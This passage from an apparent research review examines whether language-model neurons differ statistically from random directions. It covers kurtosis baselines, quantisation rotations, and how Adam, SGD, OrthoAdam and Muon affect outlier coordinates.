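E[r⁴] − 4E[r]E[r³] + 6E[r]²E[r²] − 3E[r]⁴ ≈ 1.500 − 1.273 + 0.477 − 0.076 = 0.628

Dividing by 0.341² gives a kurtosis of 5.4.

An untrained layer produces this kind of noise and so passes the test. If its weights are independent Gaussian draws and its biases are zero, the pre-activations at any one token are independent draws from a single Gaussian, whatever the input. The post-activations then have a kurtosis of about 5.4 along the neuron axes and about 3 after a random rotation.

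The size of this baseline varies widely. The same calculation for other cases, with Gaussian pre-activations whose standard deviation is 1, gives:

| Nonlinearity | Mean of the pre-activations | Kurtosis of the post-activations |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 2.8 |
| ReLU | 0 | 5.4 |
| ReLU | −1 | 23 |
| ReLU | −2 | 192 |
| GELU | 0 | 6.1 |
| SwiGLU, two independent readings | 0 | 22 |

A ReLU neuron with a mean pre-activation of −2 is active on 2.3% of tokens. A trained layer whose biases keep most neurons switched off could therefore have a kurtosis near 200 even if its pre-activations were Gaussian noise. The baseline for GELU and SwiGLU also depends on the standard deviation of the pre-activations. GELU is almost linear near zero, so very small pre-activations leave the kurtosis near 3.

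### Controls for the nonlinearity

The most direct remedy is to run the test on pre-activations, which are linear readings of the residual stream that φ has not yet distorted. If these readings have heavier tails than random mixtures of them, training has probably aligned the neurons' input weights with unusual directions. A gated neuron has two such readings, and each needs its own test. Pre-activations are not what the layer passes on, so a full account also needs measurements after the nonlinearity.

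Post-activations should be compared with those of an untrained network of the same design, run on the same text, because even an untrained network can appear to have structure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using both the trained models and versions with random weights. They used an automated pipeline to describe each direction the autoencoders learned and score how well the description predicted where that direction was active. In many settings, random models scored about as well as trained ones. Scores fell to around chance only when they replaced each token's input vector with fresh Gaussian noise at every occurrence.

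Heap and colleagues made some of their random models by redrawing every weight matrix with the mean and variance of the trained one. On several measures, these models were closer to the trained models than networks at initialisation were, and Heap and colleagues suspect that differences in the size of the weights are responsible. The choice of random model matters for a kurtosis test because the baselines for GELU and SwiGLU change with the size of the pre-activations, so a network at initialisation may give the wrong baseline for a trained one.

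Neither kind of random network reproduces the means and correlations of the trained layer's pre-activations. To match them, the researcher draws Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real pre-activations, applies the nonlinearity and measures the kurtosis. For a ReLU neuron whose pre-activations average 2 standard deviations below zero, this raises the baseline from 5.4, the value for zero-mean pre-activations, to 192. Any kurtosis above this baseline must come from non-Gaussian structure in the pre-activations.

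In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues used a weaker form of this control that matched only the mean and standard deviation. They fed a small random feed-forward network either sparse features in superposition or Gaussian noise. A sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the sparse inputs from few active units much more easily than the noise, but this difference nearly vanished for the network's outputs. They concluded that random feed-forward networks produce fairly sparse outputs almost regardless of the input.

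The controls test for different things, so a layer may pass one and fail another. Suppose training only lowered the biases until each neuron was active on 2% of tokens. The layer's kurtosis would be far higher than an untrained network's but only equal to that of its matched Gaussian baseline. Training would have changed the distribution along the neuron axes without aligning them with any particular structure in the text.

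### Extreme coordinates and uneven scales

A single unusual coordinate can produce a high per-token kurtosis, so a high value is not evidence that the other coordinates are unusual. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) models a transformer's hidden state as Gaussian noise with a constant α added to one coordinate. With 1,000 coordinates, noise of standard deviation 1 and α = 30, the kurtosis of each token's vector is about 225. A random rotation spreads the constant over all coordinates, adding roughly 1 to each in magnitude, and the kurtosis returns to 3. Across tokens, however, even the extreme coordinate has a kurtosis of 3, because its values are Gaussian noise around a mean of 30.

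Lehky and colleagues call the general pattern "pseudosparseness". They simulated 100 neurons responding to 10,000 stimuli. In one simulation, a different random set of neurons responded strongly to each stimulus, while in the other the same neurons always did. The excess kurtosis per stimulus was 1.705 in both, but the average correlation between the population's responses to different stimuli was 0 in the first and 1 in the second. In recordings from the macaque visual system, this correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.98, so much of what looked like sparse coding may have been a fixed pattern of strong and weak neurons.

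The same check works for a feed-forward layer. As a further precaution, one can subtract each neuron's mean over all tokens and divide by its standard deviation before computing the kurtosis of each row. This removes the constant in the model with one extreme coordinate and the differences in spread between neurons in the layer with uneven neurons.

Some published figures measure only this unevenness. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues first compute the root-mean-square size s_j of each coordinate over all inputs. Their kurtosis is the average of s_j⁴ across coordinates, divided by the square of the average of s_j². It equals 1 when all coordinates are the same size and approaches d, the number of coordinates, when one is far larger than the rest. They apply it to the residual stream, where it suits their aim of finding oversized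 coordinates. But a layer in which each neuron fired on its own 2% of tokens, all at the same strength, would score 1, the minimum. Values on this scale are not comparable with those from either version of the test.

A few extreme tokens can also inflate a neuron's kurtosis, because, as Hyvärinen and Oja warn, a few observations can determine the kurtosis of a sample. If a neuron has Gaussian values on 100,000 tokens, changing one value to 100 standard deviations raises its kurtosis from 3 to about 830. Language models produce very large activations on a few tokens, so a careful test reports medians over neurons and repeats the calculation without the most extreme tokens.

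Milder differences in scale between tokens also distort the comparison. If all of a token's activations share a scale factor that varies between tokens, and the activations average zero, this variation multiplies the kurtosis of every direction by the same amount. In the layer with uneven tokens, that amount is 25.5. Neurons with an underlying kurtosis of 6 and random directions with 3 would then measure about 153 and 77, widening the gap from 3 to about 77. Dividing each token's vector by its length removes most of this effect.

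Liu and Han normalise tokens in this way before they search for heavy-tailed directions, but they do so to help the search converge. With a million tokens from GPT-2 Small, the search met its strictest convergence criterion in 2 of the 12 layers without normalisation and in 8 with it.

Responses to natural images can be heavy-tailed without singling out any axes. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) compared filters chosen for their heavy-tailed responses with a random set of uncorrelated filters. The chosen filters removed only about 3% more redundancy from the images. The paper also compared two models of the responses. One treats all directions as statistically alike and gives only the length of the response vector an unusual distribution. It fitted significantly better than the other, which has independent heavy-tailed axes. Similarly, high kurtosis along a layer's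 neurons would not show that the neuron basis is privileged if random directions had it too.

### Stronger rivals than a random rotation

A random rotation is a weak baseline because each rotated axis mixes all the neurons together. Higher kurtosis along the neuron axes than along randomly rotated ones shows that the neuron axes are unusual, but many other sets of axes may be just as unusual, or more so.

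Neurons can also be compared with the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA). These are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, regardless of the shape of their distribution. If activations along these principal components had tails as heavy as those of the neurons, the neurons' advantage over random directions would not be specific to the neuron basis. PCA also helps with unequal variances, because rescaling each principal component to variance 1 (whitening) prevents a few high-variance neurons from dominating randomly drawn directions.

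Independent component analysis (ICA) goes further by whitening the data and then searching for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. Hyvärinen and Oja explain why this can recover independent non-Gaussian sources from data that mix them. Any blend of the sources is closer to a Gaussian than the sources themselves, so kurtosis is most extreme at the sources. If a layer's neurons were independent and heavy-tailed, ICA would return the neuron axes.

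Liu and Han applied ICA to the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. The directions it found were much less Gaussian than those of publicly available sparse autoencoders, which were much less Gaussian than random directions. The heavy-tailed directions in these models therefore need not line up with any coordinate axis. For a feed-forward layer, it is useful to measure how non-Gaussian the neurons are compared with both random directions and the most non-Gaussian directions a search can find.

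The upper end of that scale needs a safeguard, because a search can find heavy tails in noise. For example, in 100,000 tokens of pure Gaussian noise in 3,072 dimensions, a search could pick the direction that points at one of the tokens. That token's reading would be about 55, while the others would have a standard deviation of about 1, so the kurtosis along this direction would be about 92. On new tokens it would be 3. The kurtosis must therefore be measured on tokens that weren't used in the search.

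Maximising kurtosis can also find directions that are real but useless. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) compute kurtosis from weights instead of activations. They multiply a neuron's weight vector by the model's output matrix, which gives one number per token in the vocabulary, and take the kurtosis of those numbers. Neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts score high. The median one scored above 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2 7B, and above 95% in OLMo 7B.

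Avrahamy and colleagues then rotate a neuron's weight vector to raise this kurtosis, with a penalty for straying too far from the original, and recover several separate concepts from one neuron. High kurtosis is a useful clue to meaning but doesn't guarantee it. The search tends to drift towards "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in training and have vectors of extreme length, so the researchers have to exclude these tokens. When they applied a standard ICA algorithm to the weights of Gemma 2 2B as a baseline, the resulting directions described the neurons' behaviour no better than chance.

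Kurtosis can also measure how closely a learned direction aligns with the neurons. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* applies it to the weights that each feature in a sparse dictionary places on a feed-forward layer's neurons. A feature concentrated on a few neurons has high kurtosis, while a random direction has excess kurtosis of about zero. By a related measure, about 92% of the features were spread over many neurons, 4% lay mostly on one neuron, and 4% lay on roughly ten. Examining features individually is useful because a layer's average kurtosis can be high even if most of its features are spread out.

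### What a positive result licenses

If a trained layer's post-activations have heavier tails along the neuron axes than along random directions, the gap should be compared with the untrained and matched Gaussian baselines. If it exceeds both, and remains after normalising the tokens, standardising the neurons and removing the most extreme tokens and neurons, then the statistical claim holds for that layer. Its neuron axes differ from random directions, and neither the nonlinearity acting on Gaussian noise nor uneven scales explains the difference. The size of the gap in real feed-forward layers has to be measured.

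The result would not show whether the nonlinearity or the optimizer caused the difference. Telling these apart requires training runs that change one and hold the other fixed.

The kurtosis test also would not settle the semantic or the convergent claim. Kurtosis depends on how often and how strongly a neuron activates, but not on which tokens activate it. Randomly shuffling a neuron's values among tokens would therefore destroy its meaning but leave its across-token kurtosis unchanged.

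## What do feed-forward activations look like along neuron axes and random directions?

Most published measurements of the hidden layer come from engineers who want models to run faster. Some look for neurons they can skip because their activations are zero or close to zero. Others store activations in fewer bits, and rotate them first because a few very large values would otherwise make the rounding coarse. Interpretability researchers have added some statistics for single neurons.

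### How many neurons are active at once

ReLU sets inactive neurons to exactly zero, so counting the active ones is easy. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) trained T5-Base, a language model with ReLU feed-forward layers, and tracked the share of nonzero post-activations. It started at about 50%, as expected with random weights, and fell to an average of 2.7%, with individual layers between 1.1% and 12%. Which neurons were inactive varied from token to token. In the first layer of a pretrained T5-Base, 93.5% of neurons were active on fewer than 10% of 409,600 tokens, but every neuron was active on some.

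Newer models with a squared ReLU follow the same pattern. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% while a 162-million-parameter model trained. In the much larger Nemotron-H-8B, the share was 92.7%.

Such rare activity implies heavy tails, which need not reflect anything about what the neurons respond to. With Gaussian pre-activations, a ReLU neuron's kurtosis rises from 5.4 when it is active on half of tokens to 39 at 10% and about 160 at 2.7%. Squaring the ReLU raises the kurtosis of a neuron active on half of tokens from 5.4 to 25.

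Li and colleagues also found that sparse activity does not depend on meaningful training data. When they trained an image classifier on random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active on average. Activity also became sparse when they replaced the images with random pixels. They suspect that the training process causes the sparsity, because the first gradient steps lower the activations in a simplified model.

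SwiGLU layers have almost no exact zeros because their Swish function shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. SwiGLU is still the most widely used gated variant, according to *Prox* (2026). *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had 94.8% zeros when trained with ReLU and 0.0002% when trained with Swish.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured the largest share of a gated model's post-activations that can be set to zero while the model keeps 99% of its accuracy. At each token, they zeroed the post-activations with the smallest magnitudes. Across 13 pretrained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, this share ranged from 44% to 74%.

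Small coordinates matter little in any basis, so these numbers are less striking than they look. Even in a Gaussian vector, the smaller half of the coordinates holds only 7% of the squared length. The vector entering the layer, which comes from the residual stream, gives a better comparison. When Szatkowski and colleagues applied the same procedure to it, the models tolerated only 28% to 54% zeros, and all 13 tolerated more in the post-activations, by 5 to 32 percentage points. This suggests that gated layers concentrate their signal on fewer coordinates than the residual stream does. A direct test of the neuron axes would instead delete coordinates of the same hidden vector after a random rotation.

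### The shape of the distributions

In January 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture published *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, an early survey of activation distributions. The survey plotted histograms for GPT-2 models and described the activations as nearly Gaussian with a few extreme outliers. But the histograms pooled all coordinates of the residual stream, so they don't show how any single neuron's activations are distributed. One commenter also disputed the description, finding that exponential curves fitted some of the histograms better than Gaussians did.

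Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented that activations along different directions in the residual stream have quite different distributions. In Greenblatt's unpublished work, they typically had tails close to exponential, so a logistic distribution (kurtosis 4.2) would fit better than a Gaussian. Directions selected by "neurons optimized for sparsity" were often strongly skewed or had two peaks. Greenblatt imagined that random directions would be closer to Gaussian, because each one averages many coordinates, but added that heavy-tailed quantities take a lot of averaging to become Gaussian.

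A neuron's input weights define a direction in the residual stream, so the comment applies to pre-activations. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) later computed the skew and kurtosis of every neuron's pre-activations across 100 million tokens in versions of GPT-2 small and medium and in Pythia-160M, all of which use GELU. They selected the neurons that closely matched neurons in separately trained models, which made up between 1.2% and 4.2% of the total, depending on the model. The pre-activations of these neurons were usually negative and occasionally very large, which gave them high skew and kurtosis. The remaining neurons usually had a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a Gaussian.

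Greenblatt's description therefore fits only a minority of neurons in these models. It may never have been about ordinary neurons, since few models are trained explicitly for sparsity. For most neurons, the result suggests that any heavy tails after GELU come mainly from GELU itself and from how far below zero the pre-activations lie.

However, a kurtosis of "about 3" does not rule out a small effect. With 100 million independent Gaussian values, the sampling error of kurtosis would be only about 0.0005, so a typical neuron at 3.2 would be easy to distinguish from a typical random direction at 3.0. Gurnee and colleagues used a random mixture of neurons as a baseline when they matched neurons between models, but they did not report the kurtosis of such mixtures.

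Histograms of post-activations are easy to misread, because GELU alone can make it look as if a few neurons have been selected to respond. *LLM breakdown 6/6*, a tutorial by mikexcohen, plots one layer of GPT-2 medium before and after GELU, for two short sentences. The pre-activations spread widely around a value below zero, and the post-activations pile up next to zero with a tail to the right. The tutorial also passes Gaussian noise through GELU, and the noise piles up in much the same way.

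### Why engineers rotate the hidden layer

The most direct comparisons between neuron axes and rotated axes come from work on quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. A common 4-bit scheme has 15 evenly spaced levels, and the largest activation at each token determines the spacing. If one neuron's activation is 28 times the layer's root-mean-square (RMS) activation, adjacent levels are 4 RMS apart, and every activation smaller than 2 RMS in magnitude rounds to zero.

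Rotation spreads the large value across all coordinates. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the vector of post-activations a by a Hadamard matrix H, an orthogonal matrix that computers can apply quickly. Its entries are all 1/√m or −1/√m, where m is the number of neurons, so each new coordinate is a sum of all the neurons' values with weights of equal size. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer. If one of them has the value 1,000 and the others are small, every coordinate of the rotated vector is about 9.5 or −9.5.

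The next matrix, W_out (the "down-projection"), expects the neurons in their original coordinates, so it has to undo the rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues build the inverse into its weights:

W_out a = (W_out H⁻¹)(H a)

The layer's output is unchanged apart from rounding errors, which are now smaller. However, the hidden-layer rotation has to be computed for every token. Liu and colleagues merge their rotation of the residual stream into the surrounding weights without adding computation, but they cannot merge the hidden-layer rotation into W_in because the nonlinearity lies between them. The extra computation is thus a practical consequence of the architecturally privileged basis.

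Much of the best-known evidence from this field, including the kurtosis measurements of Liu and colleagues, concerns the residual stream instead of the hidden layer. The histograms of Ashkboos and colleagues also show a feed-forward layer's input, not its neurons, as do the histograms in *KurTail* (2025), which learns rotations that minimize kurtosis.

### Kurtosis before and after rotation

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, measured the hidden layer itself. They computed the per-token version of kurtosis for the input to the down-projection, which consists of the post-activations, in five gated models. The texts were lists of random tokens for the model to memorise, but Wikipedia text gave a similar picture. They left out each text's first token, where activations are often enormous. Excess kurtosis was as follows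 for four of the models:

| Model | Input to the layer | Post-activations | Post-activations after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 222 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71 | 333 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78 | 459 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 228 | 765 | −0.13 |

The fifth model, Gemma-2-2B, had the highest post-activation value, 1,138. The rotation was a Hadamard matrix for every model except Qwen3-4B, for which the table gives the result for a dense random rotation.

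Geometry alone guarantees an excess kurtosis near zero after a random rotation, so the evidence is in the values before rotation. These are far above the simplest noise baseline for SwiGLU, which is about 19. They also exceed the values for the layer's input, so the heavy tails are not simply inherited from the residual stream.

A baseline matched to the real pre-activations could be much higher, though. If the gates acted like ReLUs and their pre-activations averaged two standard deviations below zero, Gaussian noise would give a kurtosis of about 580, higher than the kurtosis of three of the five models. Swish behaves like ReLU only when its inputs are large in magnitude, so this example may overstate the baseline for a real layer. Calculating the right baseline requires the mean and spread of each gate's pre-activations.

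The same problem affects another of their measurements. When they rounded the unrotated post-activations to 4 bits, 93% to 98% of the values became zero. The other 2% to 7% had held 69% to 81% of the vector's squared length before rounding. In a Gaussian vector, the largest 5% of coordinates would hold 28%, so the neuron axes are very different from random ones. But if the vector were Gaussian noise passed through a layer with ReLU gates and zero-mean readings, the largest 5% would hold about 68%. Much of the concentration could therefore come from the gating alone.

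### A few neurons with enormous values

Per-token kurtosis also depends heavily on the single largest activation. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 8,192 neurons per layer, the largest post-activation at a token averages 27 times the root-mean-square size. A value that large adds 27⁴/8,192, or about 65, to the token's kurtosis. At the most extreme 1% of tokens, the largest value is more than 56 times the root-mean-square size and adds about 1,200. The average kurtosis can therefore be 222 even if the other 8,191 activations have much lighter tails.

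Czakó, Kertész and Szénási (2025), in *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly*, looked at where extreme activations occur in Llama-2-7B, using a 128-token sample. Outliers in the residual stream stayed in the same few coordinates for all tokens, but the most extreme post-activations appeared on particular tokens and exceeded 1,000 in the second and second-to-last layers. *DuQuant* (2024) also found massive outliers in the input to the down-projection, in models from the LLaMA, Vicuna and Mistral families.

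If one neuron dominates one of these tokens, rotating the token with a Hadamard matrix gives coordinates of about the same size, with differing signs. If two neurons dominate, the coordinates have two sizes, because the neurons' contributions add in some and partly cancel in others. After rotation, Czakó and colleagues found one cluster of magnitudes in the second layer and two in the second-to-last, which is what one and two dominant neurons would produce.

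This may also explain why the excess kurtosis after a Hadamard rotation is slightly negative. Coordinates of equal size and evenly mixed signs have a kurtosis of only 1. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tried both kinds of rotation across the full width in Qwen3-4B. The excess kurtosis was −0.10 with the Hadamard matrix and 0.00 with the dense random one.

These spikes show that the neuron basis is statistically privileged, because a distribution with no preferred axes would almost never put nearly all of a token's squared length on one or two neurons. But the spikes involve very few neurons and tokens, so they provide little evidence about whether an ordinary neuron differs from a random direction.

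Qwen3-4B has 9,728 neurons per layer, and the QuaRot software has no ready-made Hadamard matrix of that size. One workaround is to split the neurons into 19 blocks of 512 and rotate each block separately, so that each rotation mixes only some of the neurons. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that this left an excess kurtosis of 5.9.

Rotating activations within blocks probably leaves heavy tails because a large value stays inside its block. Each block then looks roughly Gaussian, but the spread differs between blocks, and combining Gaussians with different spreads gives heavy tails. In a small sample from three layers, blocks of 128 left larger peaks than blocks of 512, and a full-width rotation brought the peaks close to the Gaussian level. So the tails disappear gradually as each new coordinate mixes more neurons. Averaging would have this effect whether the original tails came from meaningful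 features or from rectified noise.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared activations along neuron axes and random directions in a trained language model, both before and after the nonlinearity, with an untrained network as a control. Gurnee and colleagues cover pre-activations along neuron axes, and Sathyanarayanan and Xu cover post-activations along both neuron and rotated axes, but they use different models and different versions of kurtosis. Li and colleagues followed a language model from random initialization, but they only counted active neurons. Bird compared trained and untrained networks, but used small image autoencoders.

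The experiment would need no new training. The Pythia models have plain GELU layers, and their developers released checkpoints from throughout training, including the random initialization. Comparing them with a second model family that has SwiGLU layers would show whether gating changes the result. For each layer, the researcher would record activations before and after the nonlinearity on a few million tokens of ordinary text and compute each neuron's kurtosis across tokens.

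For pre-activations, the comparison can depend on how the random directions are chosen. A random rotation of the hidden layer mixes the neurons' input weights, so its new axes still favour the parts of the residual stream that W_in weights most strongly, while directions drawn at random from the whole residual stream do not. If neurons had heavier tails than random residual-stream directions but not heavier tails than random mixtures of their input weights, the difference would come from the parts of the residual stream that W_in favours and not from the individual neurons.

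For post-activations, the researcher would compare the trained layer with the untrained checkpoint and the matched Gaussian baseline. If the trained layer exceeded both, the comparison with random directions before the nonlinearity could show whether the excess comes from individual neurons or from the region they share. The researcher should report the full spread across neurons as well as the median, because the GPT-2 measurements suggest that a few percent of neurons may behave very differently from the rest.

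## Does Adam make the axes special as well?

Most language models are trained with Adam or AdamW, optimizers that set a separate step size for every weight. Each feed-forward weight belongs to one hidden neuron, so Adam, like the nonlinearity, acts along the neuron axes. Either could make neurons differ from random directions. The residual stream is the best place to isolate Adam's effect, because no elementwise nonlinearity acts along its coordinates.

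### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

Let g be the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. At every step Adam updates two running averages for each weight:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then changes the weight by

−η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for starting the averages at zero, η is the learning rate, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Every operation applies to each weight separately. The average m is called momentum, and √v̂ measures how large a weight's gradients have typically been. Dividing by √v̂ gives a weight with small but steady gradients about the same step size as one with large gradients.

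Adam's division by √v̂ makes its update depend on the choice of coordinates. If a model has two weights and its gradient on the first step is (4, 1), then m̂ and √v̂ are both (4, 1) after bias correction, so Adam moves the weights by −η(1, 1), ignoring ε. If the same model is written in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.12, 3.54), but Adam again moves by −η(1, 1), which is −η(1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. The first run therefore moves along the diagonal of the original coordinates and the second along an axis, although the model and the data are the same.

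Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves by −η(4, 1) in both cases. Momentum does not change this, because it is a weighted sum of past gradients, and rotating every term of a sum rotates the sum. SGD is therefore rotation equivariant, meaning that rotating the parameters, training, and rotating back gives the same model as ordinary training. Adam is equivariant only to reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. These are also the maps that give the same result whether applied before or after tanh.

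If the network's function does not depend on the choice of residual-stream axes, and the initial weights of each matrix are independent draws from one Gaussian, which look the same in any rotated coordinates, then the equivariance of SGD makes a training run and a rotated copy of it equally likely. After training, any token's residual-stream vector is therefore equally likely to point in every direction, and its coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a random direction. Heavy tails along the coordinates can appear only if something in the architecture, the initial weights or the training procedure treats the coordinates differently from other directions.

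### Separating the weights from the residual stream

The heavy tails that Elhage and colleagues found in 2023 must therefore have had such a cause. In a typical layer of their model, 20 to 60 of the residual stream's 1,280 coordinates reached magnitudes above 6, far out in the tails. The tails were, if anything, heavier in the version whose normalisation favoured no axis, so they did not require LayerNorm, which was an obvious candidate because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then multiplies each one by its own learned scale.

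They also considered whether numerical precision could make the axes special. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a much larger one loses some of the small number's digits. A network might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. The trained model worked practically as well after a rotation, so it did not need those coordinates, but rounding errors during training might still have favoured them.

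To test this, the researchers trained models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream. In one model, every layer used the same rotation. Apart from rounding, this model is the original network written in different coordinates, but its residual stream adds up contributions along different axes from those in which the layers store their weights. The heavy tails appeared in the layers' coordinates, about as strongly as in the ordinary model, while kurtosis in the residual stream's coordinates was almost exactly 3. This is strong evidence that rounding in the residual stream does not cause the tails.

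In another model, each read and each write had its own random rotation, so no two layers shared a set of axes. The tails nearly disappeared even in the layers' own coordinates, and the small ones that remained were mainly in the early layers. Elhage and colleagues concluded that each layer alone has only a small effect and that the layers produce the outliers together. Both rotated models trained as well as the ordinary one, so the special coordinates seem to be a side effect of training that doesn't benefit the network.

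Adam was the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depend on the coordinates. The researchers attributed the special axes to it only tentatively, because they had ruled out the other candidates but had not replaced Adam with another optimizer, and an unidentified mechanism could still have been responsible.

### Replacing Adam with SGD

Replacing Adam with SGD is practical in a small language model. In a 2024 experiment, a 12-million-parameter transformer was trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple synthetic children's stories. Excess kurtosis in the residual stream passed 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD and momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, but the final losses matched, so the difference in kurtosis doesn't simply reflect one model having learned less. Equivariance predicts the SGD result, but the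 Adam result is more informative because a lack of equivariance does not by itself imply that an optimizer produces outliers.

*From Attention to Activation* reports a similar comparison in GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. All the models in the table below had a single normalisation scale and a modified attention softmax that lets a head assign almost no attention to any token. The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

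| Optimizer | Kurtosis of the residual stream | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp divides by √v but has no momentum, so the division alone is enough to produce heavy tails. The value of 5.0 for SGD with momentum is slightly higher than equivariance predicts, so something else in the set-up may have favoured the coordinates a little.

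The paper introduces OrthoAdam, which isolates the role of the coordinates better than SGD does. OrthoAdam multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix Q, runs Adam on the result, and multiplies the step by Q⁻¹ before applying it. It still adapts its step sizes, but along directions unrelated to the coordinates of the weights. With the same number of training steps as Adam, it reached nearly the same perplexity, and the heavy tails vanished. Outliers therefore depend on Adam adapting its step sizes along the axes in which the network stores its weights, not on adaptive step sizes in general.

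He and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Shampoo and SOAP, whose directions come from the data. For a weight matrix with gradient G, Shampoo keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG and rescales the gradient along their eigenvectors. SOAP runs Adam in the coordinates defined by those eigenvectors. If the rows or columns of the weight matrix are rotated, the eigenvectors rotate with them, so the original axes have no special role in SOAP. In a 125-million-parameter model, replacing AdamW with SOAP reduced He and colleagues' version of kurtosis, which has a minimum of 1, from 61.4 to 5.1. Perplexity also improved slightly, from 15.40 to 14.80.

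Adam depends less on the coordinates as its ε increases. When ε is much larger than √v̂, the denominator is almost the same for every weight and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. In 130-million-parameter models, raising ε from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ steadily reduced the outliers. SGD also produced smaller outliers than Adam in an image classifier without attention, where both optimizers learned at similar speeds.

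### Why Adam is not the whole explanation

Adam's update rule does not obviously lead to outliers. In the two-parameter example, Adam turned a gradient close to one axis into a step along the diagonal, which would seem to spread changes across coordinates.

He and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If a training step changes the activations by Δ, the change in their fourth moment includes a term proportional to Δ, which can have either sign, and a term proportional to Δ², which is always positive. In a standard model trained without momentum, the accumulated Δ² term drove the increase in the fourth moment. Reducing the learning rate, raising ε or switching to SOAP each made this term smaller. With momentum, however, the term proportional to Δ dominated, so the account does not yet explain ordinary Adam training.

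The architecture also affects how large the outliers become. He et al. removed the normalisation layers, scaled down each layer's contribution to the residual stream, and normalised the queries and keys inside attention to keep training stable. At 7 billion parameters, with AdamW in both cases, their measure of kurtosis exceeded 600 in the standard model and peaked below 10 in the modified one. This is compatible with the results of Elhage et al., who ruled out LayerNorm as the cause of the special axes, because they only made the normalisation treat all directions alike, while He et al. removed it. A step that treats all directions alike cannot determine which axes the outliers lie on, but it can affect their size.

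The OrthoAdam results are harder to reconcile with this distinction. When the researchers restored a separate normalisation scale for each coordinate, kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 381, as expected, because those scales act along the coordinates. But kurtosis also rose to 323 when they restored only the ordinary attention softmax, which acts on attention scores and favours no residual-stream axis. In longer runs of the same GPT-2-style model, most of this effect was at the first token, where kurtosis was 446, compared with 20 at later tokens. In a Llama 2 model of similar size, OrthoAdam made no difference unless the researchers also changed the softmax. If the random rotations were uniform and everything else treated the coordinates alike, none of these models should have had coordinate-aligned outliers, so some other asymmetry probably remained in the training set-up.

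### Muon

Until recently, optimizers that ignore the coordinates were too slow or used too much memory for large models, but Muon is practical at that scale. It keeps a momentum matrix M for each weight matrix and factors it as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix Σ contains how strongly M stretches each one. Muon then discards Σ and moves the weights by −ηUVᵀ, which gives all these directions equal strength. In practice, it uses a faster approximation. If a rotation Q turns M into QM, the factorization becomes (QU)ΣVᵀ and the step becomes −ηQUVᵀ, so the step rotates in the same way. The same holds for a rotation on the other side. Muon therefore treats all directions in a feed-forward layer's hidden space alike, including the neuron axes.

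Several large models now use the Muon optimizer. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of Muon, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among later adopters. If Adam made the neuron axes special, findings about neurons in older, Adam-trained models might not apply to these newer ones.

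Developers usually keep Adam for the embeddings, the matrix that turns each token into its initial residual-stream vector. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed how much this matters for the residual stream by training Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and still 1,575 with Muon when they kept Adam for the embeddings. Using Muon for the embeddings too reduced it to 361. Those models kept a separate normalisation scale for every coordinate, which could account for some of the remaining kurtosis.

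Using Muon for the embeddings slowed training, so the researchers kept Adam for them in the final recipe and made two other changes. They used one normalisation scale for all coordinates, and they added a learned matrix after the embeddings and another before the output, which can spread outliers over many coordinates. The first change alone left an excess kurtosis of 67, and the second alone left 703. Together they reduced it to 0.04, and it stayed low when training was extended to a trillion tokens.

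### What carries over to neurons

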